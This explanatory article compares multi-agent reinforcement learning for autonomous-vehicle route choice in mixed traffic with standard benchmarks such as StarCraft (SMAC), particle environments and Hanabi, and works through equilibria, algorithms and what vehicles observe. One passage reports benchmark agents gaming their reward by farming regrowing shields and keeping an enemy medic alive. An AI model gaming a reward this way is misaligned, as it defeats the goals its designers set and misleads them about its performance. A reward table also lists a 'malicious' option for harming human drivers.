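# Why multi-agent route choice with autonomous and human drivers is harder than standard MARL benchmarks

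## Route choice as a game, and how learning vehicles enter it

In multi-agent route choice, many drivers each choose a route through the same road network, and how long each trip takes depends on the routes the others choose. Traffic researchers have studied this problem for human drivers since at least the 1950s. A newer version mixes human drivers with autonomous vehicles (AVs), here meaning any vehicles whose routes an algorithm chooses. The AVs find their routes by multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn from rewards in a shared environment.

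In *RouteRL*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) presented the software used in much of this research and called the mixed problem "significantly harder than standard MARL benchmarks". They gave five reasons in a single paragraph: an AV sees only part of the traffic, the effect of a choice changes as others learn, the number of combined choices grows very rapidly, coordination across a fleet scales badly, and human drivers are imperfect decision-makers who may adapt. They did not run a comparison with those benchmarks. Most of the experiments relevant to the claim come from the same group, at Jagiellonian University in Kraków.

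### The game drivers already play

Game theorists call the human version a congestion game. Each player chooses a set of resources, here the stretches of road that make up a route. The delay on each stretch depends on how many players use it, and each player tries to minimize the sum of the delays along their route.

Suppose 100 drivers travel each morning from a suburb to the town centre by one of two routes. Route A is short but narrow, and the trip takes 10 + x/5 minutes when x cars use it. Route B is a wide ring road that always takes 26 minutes. If all 100 drivers took A, each trip would take 30 minutes, so some drivers would save time by switching to B. Switching no longer saves time once 10 + x/5 = 26, which gives x = 80. With 80 cars on A and 20 on B, every trip takes 26 minutes, and the total travel time is 2,600 minutes.

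That state is a user equilibrium, in which no driver can arrive sooner by switching route alone. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, gave its classic statement for steady traffic. Journey times on all the routes in use are equal, and shorter than the time a single vehicle would take on any unused route. He called this condition "quite a likely one in practice", since traffic should settle once nobody gains by moving. He acknowledged that comfort and the state of the road also influence drivers, but left these factors out because they are hard to model.

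Wardrop's other criterion is the lowest average journey time, and an assignment that meets it is a system optimum. In the example, the total journey time in minutes is x(10 + x/5) + 26(100 − x), or 2,600 − 16x + x²/5, which is lowest at x = 40. The 40 drivers on A then take 18 minutes each and the 60 on B take 26. The total is 2,280 minutes, which is 320 minutes, or about 12%, below the equilibrium total.

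The equilibrium total of 2,600 minutes is what the 100 drivers would spend if route A did not exist, so their switching has eliminated the whole benefit of the short road. Yet drivers free to choose would not stay at the optimum. A driver on B who joins A as the 41st car arrives in 18.2 minutes and saves 7.8, but adds 0.2 minutes to the trip of each of the 40 drivers already there, or eight minutes in all. Total travel time therefore rises by 0.2 minutes, and by more with each further switch. The optimum also leaves 60 people travelling eight minutes longer than the other 40. The advantage of the optimum over the equilibrium varies by network, and in a worked example with three routes, Wardrop found it "not very great".

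If we count whole cars instead of using Wardrop's continuous streams, nobody gains by switching alone when route A has either 79 or 80 cars. At 79 cars, route A takes 25.8 minutes, but a driver who switched from B would bring it to 80 cars and 26 minutes, and so would gain nothing. From here on we use 80, where the times on the two routes are equal.

Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that games of this kind always have at least one equilibrium in which every player sticks to a definite choice. The reason is a quantity known as the potential, which for the two routes is

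Φ(x) = Σₖ₌₁ˣ (10 + k/5) + 26(100 − x).

When one driver changes route, Φ changes by exactly as much as that driver's travel time. Every switch that shortens the driver's own trip therefore lowers Φ. Since there are only finitely many ways to divide the drivers among the routes, a series of such switches must end, and it can end only when no driver has an improvement left. This argument assumes that drivers switch one at a time, so it does not apply when forty of them switch on the same morning.

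An equilibrium can also be a bad one. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman et al., 2025) describes a small network in which 22 drivers choose between a short route and a longer one, and cars on the short route must give way to those on the long one. If everyone takes the short route, the average trip lasts 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the long route, it lasts 65.9 seconds, and this too is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to the short route alone would have to yield to all the others. The network falls outside Rosenthal's class because the delay on one route depends on the traffic on the other. Simulated streets with junctions and traffic lights are only approximately congestion games.

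### Handing the choice to an algorithm

*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 29 real road networks built on RouteRL, describes how route choice changes when a driver delegates it to an autonomous vehicle (AV). A human chooses by habit and subjective impressions of cost, whereas an AV searches for the route that maximizes a specified reward. That reward can include other people's travel time, and a whole fleet can share the same reward.

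MARL is one of several ways to conduct that search. Psarou (2026), in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prefers it to game-theoretic solvers because they do not scale to large numbers of vehicles and routes. She also prefers it to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard tool of traffic planning, which computes aggregate flows and does not treat each vehicle as a decision-maker. These are good reasons for a researcher to use MARL, but they give less support for predicting that a company will use it.

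AV fleets already operate today. *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide from the National Association of City Transportation Officials, treats driverless taxi services as a present problem for city governments. The research assumes that such fleets choose their routes by MARL. Psarou, Akman and colleagues state this assumption openly in *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial*, the 2026 version of their position paper. They note that AVs are on public roads in several cities, and they argue from there "assuming they use" MARL. In the RouteRL paper, Akman and colleagues wrote that the routing strategies AVs will adopt "remain unknown".

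According to NACTO, city staff rarely have access to data on how robotaxis affect congestion, and companies are unlikely to share even basic trip data unless a permit requires it. The minimum data that its guide tells cities to request includes the service area, the number of vehicles, the miles driven with and without passengers, incidents, and trip origins and destinations, but not how the vehicles choose their routes.

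Today's fleets also differ from the vehicles in the experiments. A robotaxi serves one passenger after another on different trips, whereas the AVs that the Kraków group simulates are commuters' cars that each make the same trip at the same time every day. The scenario is a possible future in which, say, 40% of the drivers in a small French town let software choose their route to work.

### The formal model

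In *URB*, Akman and colleagues write a day of commuting as an Agent-Environment Cycle game, a format in which agents act one after another. It consists of seven parts, ⟨S, N, (Aᵢ), P, (Rᵢ), (Oᵢ), v⟩:

- N is the set of agents, human drivers and AVs together, each with a fixed origin, destination and departure time.
- Aᵢ is the set of routes open to agent i. A route generator computes these before the experiment starts, four for each agent in the published runs.
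- S is the set of traffic states: where every vehicle is, how fast it moves, what the traffic lights show and which routes earlier drivers have taken.
- Oᵢ is the set of things agent i may observe before it chooses. In URB an AV receives the route choices of the vehicles that left before it that day.
- v is the order of moves, which follows the departure times.
- P is the rule by which traffic evolves from one moment to the next.
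- Rᵢ is the reward of agent i, which the software computes when the day is over.

One such day is an episode. Each agent chooses a route once, before setting off, and keeps to it until it arrives. All the choices made that day form the joint action, a = (a₁, …, aₙ). A selfish AV's reward is its negative travel time, rᵢ(a) = −tᵢ(a), so a shorter trip earns a higher reward. The difficulty is that the AV controls only aᵢ, while its travel time depends on the whole joint action. Choosing route A, for example, earns −26 when 80 cars use it and −18 when 40 do.

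An agent learns a policy, a rule that turns an observation into a choice of route or a probability for each route. It makes one choice and receives one reward a day, so it has no sequence of moves to plan. Psarou and colleagues' position paper uses the field's general notation, in which an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards over many steps, but here that sum has a single term.

Travel times come from SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator that moves each vehicle individually. RouteRL connects SUMO to standard MARL software. It passes the chosen routes to the simulator, collects the travel times and returns them as rewards. AVs and human drivers accelerate and keep their distance in the same way, so any difference in the results comes only from route choice. The main text of the URB paper names the Intelligent Driver Model as the car-following model,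 but its appendix names the Krauss model, which adds random variation to acceleration and braking.

When the traffic simulation is random, the same joint action can produce different travel times. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, run SUMO both with a fixed random seed, which makes travel times repeatable for the same route choices, and with a varying seed, which doesn't.

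Real networks spread drivers out far more than the two-route example does. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) work with 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt. These travel between 306 distinct origin-destination pairs with four routes each, or 1,224 routes in total. In the French town of Provins, 523 vehicles have 517 different pairs, so hardly any two drivers choose from the same set of routes, and they slow each other down on the stretches of road that their routes share. For URB, Akman and colleagues kept half an hour of demand and dropped trips for which the route generator could not find enough alternatives, so every vehicle in the benchmark has a choice to make.

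### From human commuters to a trained fleet

An experiment begins with only human drivers. They repeat their commute for about a hundred days, updating their expectations of each route after each trip, until their choices settle. Some of them then switch to AVs, and each AV inherits the origin, destination, departure time and set of routes of the driver it replaces. The remaining humans stop learning and keep choosing routes the way they had learned to, while the AVs train over thousands of simulated days. In a final test phase, the AVs also stop learning, and the researchers measure how the trained policies perform.

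The length of each phase varies between studies. The worked examples in the RouteRL paper use 100 days of human learning and 100 days of testing. The main URB experiment has 200 days of human learning, 6,000 training days with 40% AVs, and 100 test days. Psarou and colleagues' 2026 study uses up to 300 days of human learning and 10,000 training days, also with 100 test days. A commuter making one trip a day would need more than 27 years to make 10,000 trips, but Akman and colleagues stress in the URB paper that the training episodes are virtual and need not correspond to days on a real road.

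Results are usually compared with the human baseline, the average travel time before any driver switched. This baseline may not be the user equilibrium, because human choices can stabilise without reaching one, as Akman and colleagues warn in the RouteRL paper. In the two-route example, if all 100 drivers had come to distrust route A and stayed on B, their choices would repeat every day, yet any one of them could cut the trip from 26 minutes to 10.2 by trying A again.

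What the AVs should end up doing depends on their reward. RouteRL offers six kinds, and four of them are easy to work out by hand. Suppose that 40 of the 100 drivers switch to AVs and that the remaining 60 humans keep the proportions of the equilibrium, 48 on A and 12 on B. If the AVs learned perfectly, the outcomes would be these:

| Aim of the AVs | AVs on A | Minutes on A | Average AV trip | Average human trip | Total minutes |
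|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: shorten own trip | 32 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 2,600 |
| Collaborative: shorten the fleet's trips | 16 | 22.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 2,395 |
| Altruistic: shorten everyone's trips | 0 | 19.6 | 26.0 | 20.9 | 2,293 |
| Malicious: lengthen the humans' trips | 40 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.3 | 2,741 |

If the 40 AVs learn perfectly to minimize their own travel times, they make the same choices as the drivers they replaced, and everybody still needs 26 minutes. Selfish AVs that fail to beat the human baseline have therefore not necessarily learned badly. They can beat it if the humans had not reached equilibrium, if the AVs reach a better equilibrium, or if the AVs have traffic information that the humans lacked.

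The collaborative fleet gains by using the short road less, though the humans who stay on A gain more. This outcome depends on the humans keeping their routes. With route A at 22.8 minutes, the 12 humans on B would have good reason to move to A, but the experiment does not let them. RouteRL can let humans adapt after the switch, but the main runs described here do not use that option.

### How the vehicles learn

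A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, without being told which choice is right. It makes a choice, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that choices that led to high rewards become more likely. It also has to explore by occasionally taking a route that looks worse, because it can learn about a route only by driving it.

Some algorithms learn values. The agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the reward that route a brings after observation o, and after each trip it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward r it has just received:

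Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r − Q(o, a)].

With α = 0.2, this is the same calculation that URB's human drivers use to update their expected travel times. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, raising or lowering the probability of choosing a route according to the reward it produced. Actor-critic methods do both. An "actor" chooses the route, a "critic" estimates the expected reward, and the actor learns from the difference between that estimate and the actual reward.

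The Kraków group takes its algorithms from two families. Under independent learning each vehicle learns alone and treats all the others as part of the environment:

- IQL, independent Q-learning, gives each vehicle its own neural network for estimating Q. It often works in practice but has no guarantee of settling down.
- IPPO, independent proximal policy optimisation, is an actor-critic method that limits how far a single update can move the policy.
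- REINFORCE is the plainest way to adjust a policy directly. It changes the probability of each chosen route in proportion to the reward that followed.

Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the vehicles pool information while they learn and act on their own observations afterwards:

- MAPPO, multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, works like IPPO except that the critic sees information from the whole system during training.
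- VDN, value decomposition networks, learns a value for the team as the sum of the vehicles' individual values, so that each vehicle can tell its own contribution from a shared reward.
- QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network under one restriction: a rise in any vehicle's individual value may never lower the team's value. Each vehicle can then pick its own best route, and the picks together are also the best joint action according to the learned values.

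The position paper adds independent and multi-agent versions of soft actor-critic, a method that keeps a policy exploring by rewarding it for staying somewhat random.

The algorithm families differ in their goals as well as in their use of information. In the main URB experiment, the reward was the vehicle's own travel time for IQL and IPPO, and the group's travel time for MAPPO and QMIX. A difference between their scores therefore reflects both the algorithm and the goal. In the 100-driver example, the goal alone determines whether 32 or 16 AVs should take route A.

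## What standard multi-agent benchmarks ask of an algorithm

MARL researchers usually compare their algorithms on a small set of simulated games. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 75 papers, of which half used a single test environment and another 30% used two. The most popular environments were the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) and the Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE). Comparing route choice with standard benchmarks therefore mostly means comparing it with games in which small teams fight battles or move points around a plane.

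### StarCraft battles

StarCraft II is a commercial strategy game in which players build economies and armies. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) leaves out the economy and keeps the battles. In its 14 scenarios, the learning side has between 2 and 27 units, each controlled by a separate agent. An agent sees only what lies within a fixed distance of its unit. At every step it can move, stop or attack an enemy within range, which gives it between 7 and 70 possible actions, depending on the scenario.

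The whole team receives the same reward, which grows with the damage the team does and includes bonuses for killing enemy units and winning. Researchers report the win rate, the share of test battles in which the team destroys the enemy before time runs out. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) gives the time limit as 100 steps on a map with three marines a side and 150 steps on the map 3s5z, where each side has three stalkers and five zealots.

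Some maps require a long plan. On 3s_vs_5z, three stalkers fight five zealots. The stalkers can shoot from a distance but would lose at close quarters, so they have to keep retreating and shooting for at least 100 steps. A good early move may therefore be rewarded only much later.

The game's built-in AI may have no effect on the enemy units it nominally commands. In *SMAClite*, Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) varied this AI's difficulty level on three maps, and the enemy units behaved identically each time. Removing the AI player changed neither the units' behaviour nor the rewards. They concluded that the enemy units follow a single order in the map file, which is to march towards a certain point and attack anything on the way.

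Each SMAC map also starts every battle with the same units in the same places. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) instead draws unit types and starting positions at random for each battle. Its maps have 5, 10 or 20 units on the learning side and up to 23 on the opposing side.

### Particles, cards, football and social dilemmas

An MPE episode typically has two or three agents moving as points on a plane with simple physics for 25 steps. Simple Spread and Speaker-Listener are cooperative tasks with no opponent. In Simple Spread, the agents share a reward for covering a set of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker-Listener, one agent knows which landmark is the target and has to tell the other agent, which moves.

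Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards so that each sees every hand except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and share one score of up to 25 points. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI. It has no opponent either, and the hard part is working out what a partner meant by a hint.

Google Research Football simulates matches of up to eleven players a side against a scripted team and rewards goals. A full match lasts 3,000 steps, but MARL papers often use short drills. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, used drills with three attackers against two opponents and four against three. Ellis and colleagues point out that players can see the entire state of the game, which makes coordination easier.

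Of these benchmarks, Melting Pot has incentives closest to those of traffic. Each player has its own reward, and the players' interests partly conflict. The games take place in grid worlds with up to 16 players and usually last a thousand steps or more. Melting Pot also tests trained agents with co-players they did not meet in training. It inspired Rutherford and colleagues' STORM, in which agents choose their move in a game such as the prisoner's dilemma by gathering resources on a grid.

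### How much experience the algorithms get

StarCraft II is slow for a benchmark. One copy runs a small map at about 83 steps per second, compared with 83,000 for the original MPE and 2,100 for Hanabi. Rutherford and colleagues rewrote many of these environments so that thousands of copies could run in parallel on one graphics processor. SMAX, their replacement for the StarCraft benchmark SMAC, reaches 2.7 million steps per second on the same small map with 10,000 copies running. Training with a PPO-family algorithm takes about ten minutes in SMAX, a minute and a half in MPE and seven and a half hours in Hanabi. Samvelyan and colleagues needed 8 to 16 hours for each run of the original SMAC.

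The algorithms use this speed. According to *MATCHA* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they usually need millions or tens of millions of interactions with the environment. Some methods need fewer because they learn a model of the environment and train inside it, but training them on SMAC commonly takes days.

Ellis and colleagues trained each algorithm on SMACv2 for 10 million steps. In the main URB experiment, each AV chooses a route 6,000 times. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because successive steps of a battle resemble each other, while each route choice is a complete episode. Still, algorithms that researchers developed using abundant experience have very little experience to learn from in traffic.

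### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The easier SMAC maps no longer separate good algorithms from very good ones. *MAGIC* (2026) reports these final win rates, in per cent, for two established algorithms and for the new method it proposes:

| Map | QMIX | MAPPO | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 92 | 94 | 98 |
| 5m_vs_6m (five marines against six) | 79 | 91 | 96 |
| corridor (six zealots against 24 zerglings) | 48 | 55 | 83 |
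| SMACv2, five Protoss units a side | 37 | 48 | 67 |

Results for the same algorithm vary between papers. Ellis and colleagues wrote in 2022 that both QMIX-type and MAPPO-type methods performed strongly on all SMAC maps, which is hard to reconcile with results of 48% and 55% on corridor. Differences in tuning and training length probably explain much of the gap. In Hanabi, Rutherford and colleagues obtained average scores of 24.18 with IPPO and 23.95 with MAPPO, close to the maximum of 25. Their agents played with the partners they had trained with, so these scores do not measure how well they play with unfamiliar partners.

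A high reward in SMAC does not always mean good play. Protoss units have shields that regrow, and SMAC rewarded agents for damaging them. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Samvelyan recalls that agents learned to exploit the regrowth to collect more reward. Michalski and colleagues saw a similar exploit in SMAClite, their lightweight copy of SMAC. Their agents left an enemy medic alive until last, because every soldier it healed could be damaged again. They scored 24.6 points, when the maximum should have been 20. Selfish route choice avoids this problem because the reward is the travel time itself.

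### Whether the tasks need observation, memory or coordination

Ellis and colleagues trained agents on SMAC that observed only their unit's identity and the current timestep. Such agents learn an open-loop policy, which sets what to do at each step but cannot react to the battle. Open-loop policies trained with MAPPO did as well as policies with full observations on four maps, including 3s5z, and won often on several others. At least one of MAPPO and QMIX found a good open-loop policy on 10 of the 14 maps.

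SMAC contains little randomness. If a battle always starts the same way and the enemy always responds the same way, a fixed sequence of moves can win it. An open-loop policy, which follows such a sequence, failed on every map of SMACv2, where teams and positions are random.

Route choice can have the same weakness. If the same drivers make the same trips every day, the humans repeat their choices, and the simulator runs with a fixed random seed, then the same list of routes for the AVs is best every day, and each AV only has to memorise its own route. Observations become more useful when traffic or human choices vary from day to day.

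Good scores can also depend on facing the same opponent as in training. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon et al., 2026) trained MAPPO and QMIX against the standard SMAX enemy. Win rates were near 100% but collapsed when the enemy changed its strategy. After training against several strategies, the teams won about 60% of battles against those strategies and about 20% against new ones. Adding a component that inferred the enemy's strategy from the battle so far helped only slightly. The enemies in these tests reacted to events but did not learn.

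Newer versions of SMAC vary the opponents. *MARPO* (2025) describes SMAC-HARD, which switches at random between several scripted opponents. *SLICR* (2026) adds enemy teams that were trained beforehand and no longer learn, and reserves some of them for the final test.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) made a related criticism in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. They argued that agents that learn together often settle on conventions and make little use of what they observe. In their case study, these conventions failed when the partner did not adapt.

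The same group then tested the benchmarks more widely in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026). They trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios, with and without a recurrent network, which lets an agent carry information from one step to the next. They counted memory as useful if the recurrent agents scored reliably higher over ten training runs and their actions depended on the past. Only 16 scenarios (43%) met both conditions.

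That percentage depends heavily on which scenarios are included. Memory helped in all 12 SMAX maps and all three MPE tasks, but in none of the 16 layouts of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In five of those layouts, the agents can see everything anyway. Without Overcooked, memory helped in 16 of 21 scenarios. Hanabi also counts as a case where memory did not help, but the researchers attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO failing to use memory well. Their method measures what particular algorithms learned, so a better algorithm could give a different result.

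The SMAX result and the success of open-loop policies on SMAC can both be true, because SMAX has different enemies and dynamics. A recurrent agent may also use its memory simply to keep track of time, which an open-loop agent receives directly. Memory also doesn't help consistently. In *BatchParScale* (2026), a network without memory won 65% of battles on the SMAX version of 5m_vs_6m, while a recurrent one won 35%. That comparison used only three training runs per network, compared with ten in the study of 37 scenarios.

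The evidence for coordination is stronger. In 30 of the 37 scenarios, the 2026 study found that one agent's past helps to predict a teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate's own past reveals. Agents in most of these benchmarks therefore respond to each other over time, even where they could manage without memory.

### Comparison with route choice

Several benchmarks do include vehicles. Akman and colleagues name Flow and RESCO as successful examples from traffic research. In Flow, learned policies mainly control how vehicles accelerate, and in RESCO they control traffic lights. In GPUDrive, a fast driving simulator, agents learn to steer and accelerate towards a nearby goal. None of the three tests route choice, so the games remain the relevant comparison.

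| Property | SMAC and SMACv2 | Other standard games | Route choice in URB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agents | 2 to 27 | 2 to 5 in Hanabi, up to 16 in Melting Pot | Hundreds in the larger networks |
| Motives | One reward for the whole team | Shared in Hanabi, mixed in Melting Pot | Humans are selfish; AVs may be selfish or share a reward |
| Participants that do not learn | Scripted enemy, the same in training and testing | None in Hanabi, unfamiliar co-players in Melting Pot | Human drivers, normally fixed while the AVs train |
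| Decisions per agent and episode | Often 100 or more | 25 in MPE, 3,000 in a full football match | One, usually among four routes |
| Cost of one episode | About two seconds on 3s5z | Under a millisecond in MPE | Up to hours for a real-size city |
| Simulator and place of use | The same game | The same game | SUMO stands in for real streets |

The StarCraft time assumes that a battle on 3s5z lasts the full 150 steps, at the 0.013 seconds per step that Michalski and colleagues measured. It excludes the time agents need to choose actions and learn. The figure for cities comes from Akman and colleagues, and smaller road networks take less time.

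**Number of agents.** If 40% of the 1,035 simulated drivers in Ingolstadt switched to AVs, 414 agents would learn at once, about 15 times as many as on the largest SMAC map. But Samvelyan and colleagues mention MARL research on grid worlds with hundreds to millions of agents, though with much simpler dynamics. More agents also don't always make a task harder. Ellis and colleagues found no real change in difficulty between 5 and 20 units on the SMACv2 maps with equal sides.

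**Motives.** Samvelyan and colleagues chose cooperative tasks partly because mixed motives complicate evaluation by making an agent's score depend on which opponents it meets. Route choice has this complication, unlike the most popular benchmarks, but Melting Pot has it too.

Congestion also produces a pattern of rewards that SMAC hardly tests. According to *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), SMAC's payoffs are nearly monotonic, which roughly means that a good action for one unit stays good whatever its teammates do. This is often untrue in traffic. If a narrow street has room for only one AV, each of two AVs should take it only when the other does not. QMIX cannot represent such payoffs exactly because it restricts how individual values combine, so good results in SMAC are weak evidence that it will perform well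 under congestion.

Human drivers who changed their routes in response to AVs would make route choice harder than a battle against a scripted enemy. The usual experiments leave out this adaptation, and the AVs face the same humans in the final test as in training. In this respect, a standard URB run is less demanding than Kim and colleagues' tests with unseen opponents.

**Fidelity.** A StarCraft agent competes in the game it trained in, while a routing policy would eventually have to work on real streets. The SMAClite experiments suggest that even a small mismatch between training and deployment can hurt performance substantially. Agents that scored 20 on the 3s5z scenario in SMAClite scored 9 when Michalski and colleagues moved them to the original SMAC without further training. Some of the skill did transfer, since the agents had scored 3 in the original SMAC at the start of their training.

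SUMO differs from real traffic in more ways than SMAClite differs from SMAC. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write that rule-based driver models like SUMO's reproduce important overall patterns but do not capture the variety of individual behaviour well. The overall patterns probably matter more for routing, because travel times depend mainly on how many vehicles share a road. These differences are a problem for using the policies in a city, but they do not make the URB task harder, because URB also trains and tests its agents in the same simulator.

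### Where the games are harder

StarCraft and football are clearly harder than route choice, as researchers now study it, in two ways. The first is episode length. A unit with seven actions available at each of 100 steps has up to 7¹⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10⁸⁴) possible action sequences, before counting its teammates' actions, whereas an AV in URB chooses once among four routes.

Standard benchmarks also require an algorithm to assign delayed credit. When a StarCraft team wins after 100 steps, the algorithm has to work out which earlier moves helped. If an AV makes only one choice, the algorithm doesn't have to divide credit among that AV's decisions, but it still cannot separate the delay caused by that choice from the delay caused by other drivers' choices.

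Finding good actions is also easier for a single vehicle than for a SMAC team. Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that insufficient exploration limited algorithms on many of the hardest SMAC maps, where a team may rarely find a winning tactic by chance. An AV can try all four of its routes in four days, though the travel times it records depend on what everyone else did on those days.

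## What a vehicle knows when it picks a route

The first obstacle Akman and colleagues list is partial observability, meaning an agent must choose a route without seeing the full state of the traffic. Before it departs, an AV receives only a short summary of that state, and the summary differs from study to study.

### What the AVs observe

The Kraków group has used at least four designs. Three are from studies described above. In another, from *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and turned 377 of them into AVs.

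| Study | What an AV observes before it chooses |
|---|---|
| Psarou and colleagues, two-route network | Its own departure time and the number of earlier cars on each route |
| Akman and colleagues, Csömör | A score for each route, based on vehicles with the same origin and destination that left in the last five minutes, with AVs and humans scored separately |
| Akman and colleagues, URB | The route choices of all vehicles that left earlier that day |
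| Psarou and colleagues, Ingolstadt and Provins | An estimated travel time for each route, based on earlier vehicles with the same origin and destination, plus its own origin, destination and departure time |

The Csömör score gives more weight to recent departures. Each vehicle adds the number of seconds between the start of the five-minute window and its departure, so a car that left one minute ago adds 240 and a car that left four minutes ago adds 60. Different sets of departures can produce the same score, since those two cars together add 300, the same as a single car leaving now.

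An AV's departure time never changes, so it carries no information for a vehicle that trains its own neural network. In the RouteRL paper, Akman and colleagues recommend including it in the observation when several vehicles share one network, because that network has to choose routes for vehicles in different situations.

Counting only vehicles with the same origin and destination works well in Csömör, where the 1,200 drivers share four origin-destination pairs. An average of about 25 vehicles leave on an AV's pair every five minutes. In Provins, 523 vehicles have 517 different pairs, so at most six vehicles, human or AV, have a predecessor on their pair. In Ingolstadt, up to 729 of the 1,035 vehicles have a predecessor, but its travel time is available only after its trip ends. The average trip in Ingolstadt takes about four minutes, so a car that left two minutes ago has usually not finished.

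As the paper describes it, URB's observation is not limited to vehicles with the same origin and destination, but the two ready-made observations in RouteRL's source code count only those vehicles. The default one also includes the AV's departure time, according to the *PettingZoo environment* page of RouteRL's manual. If the URB runs used either version, nearly all AVs in Provins observed only zero counts when they chose their routes.

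The manual and the code also differ on the version without the departure time. RouteRL's *Observations*, another manual page, describes this version as counting only earlier departures. The code counts departures within a time window before and after the vehicle's own, including those of vehicles that have not yet chosen a route that day.

### Delays that an AV cannot see coming

In the earlier two-route example, route A takes 10 + x/5 minutes when x cars use it, and route B always takes 26. Suppose the 100 drivers leave one after another and an AV is the 70th. It observes that 55 earlier cars took A and 14 took B. If it takes A and none of the 30 later drivers do, its trip takes 21.2 minutes. If all of them do, it takes 27.2 minutes. B is faster if more than 24 of the 30 take A, but the AV can't determine whether they will from the number of earlier cars on each route.

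The formula somewhat overstates the problem because it makes every car's delay depend on the whole day's traffic. On a single-lane road without junctions, a car delays only the cars behind it, a property traffic engineers call first in, first out. An AV on such a road would need to know only about the vehicles ahead.

At a junction, a car can also be delayed by one that set off after it. In the two-route network with a yield sign, cars on the short route must give way to cars on the longer one. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* measures each AV's effect on the others by rerunning a simulated day with one AV removed at a time. In one example, AVs 1, 3 and 5 set off in that order. AV 3 took the short route and the other two took the longer one. AV 3 would have arrived 21 seconds sooner without AV 1, and 9.6 seconds sooner without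 AV 5. When AV 3 chose its route, it could observe AV 1's choice, but AV 5 had not chosen yet.

A driver who leaves later can also get ahead by starting closer to a shared road. Someone who leaves home at 8:00 and reaches a bridge at 8:10 may queue behind a person who lives beside the bridge and left at 8:05. An observation limited to the AV's own origin and destination leaves that person out, whatever time they leave. Navigation apps report current speeds on a road wherever the cars came from, so many human drivers today have more information about current traffic than these simulated AVs do.

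The earliest vehicles have the least traffic to observe. RouteRL partly avoids this problem because, in its standard procedure, only drivers who leave after the first quarter of departure times become AVs. Every AV therefore departs after some other vehicles, though these may not share its origin and destination.

An AV can still learn to predict things it cannot observe. If about 24 of the 30 later drivers take route A every day, the AV will learn over repeated trips how long A takes on average. This works less well when the later drivers are AVs that are also learning, because their policies change during training and none of the four observations includes the other vehicles' current policies.

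### One decision per trip

In many MARL tasks, memory makes up for a limited view. A StarCraft unit that loses sight of an enemy can use a recurrent network to keep track of where the enemy was. An AV in RouteRL receives one observation and makes one choice, so it has nothing from earlier in the episode to remember.

Memory from one day to the next could help, because if roadworks last a week, yesterday's travel times are informative today. Human drivers in URB have this kind of memory while they are learning. The AVs do not observe yesterday's traffic and retain past experience only in their trained networks. Once training stops, they can adjust to the roadworks only if the effects show up in that day's observation.

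URB lists the single route choice per day as a limitation and states that changing routes during the trip would be "even more challenging". An AV that could change routes mid-trip could turn off before a blocked junction and react to vehicles that left after it did. Memory would become useful, because a queue the AV passed earlier might be heading for the same bridge. The algorithm would also have to work out which of several turns caused a long trip, as it does with the moves in a StarCraft battle.

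If traffic does not react to a single AV, giving that AV the option to change routes cannot lengthen its best achievable average trip, because it does not have to use the option. This guarantee does not hold for a fleet of selfish AVs. If forty of them detect the same queue and turn into the same side street, they may move the queue there.

### The theory of deciding with partial information

The standard model for a team whose members each see only part of the situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

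- a set of agents, a set of states S, and a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a leads from state s to state s′;
- a set of observations Oᵢ for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations;
- a single reward R(s, a) that the whole team shares;
- a horizon T, the number of steps.

Each agent's policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might have received. The agents can agree on their policies in advance but cannot pool their observations while acting. A solution is a set of policies with the highest expected total reward.

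When agents have different rewards, as selfish AVs do, the model becomes a partially observable Markov game, which is the definition Psarou and colleagues use in the two-route study. Such a game has no single best solution for everyone, so researchers look for equilibria.

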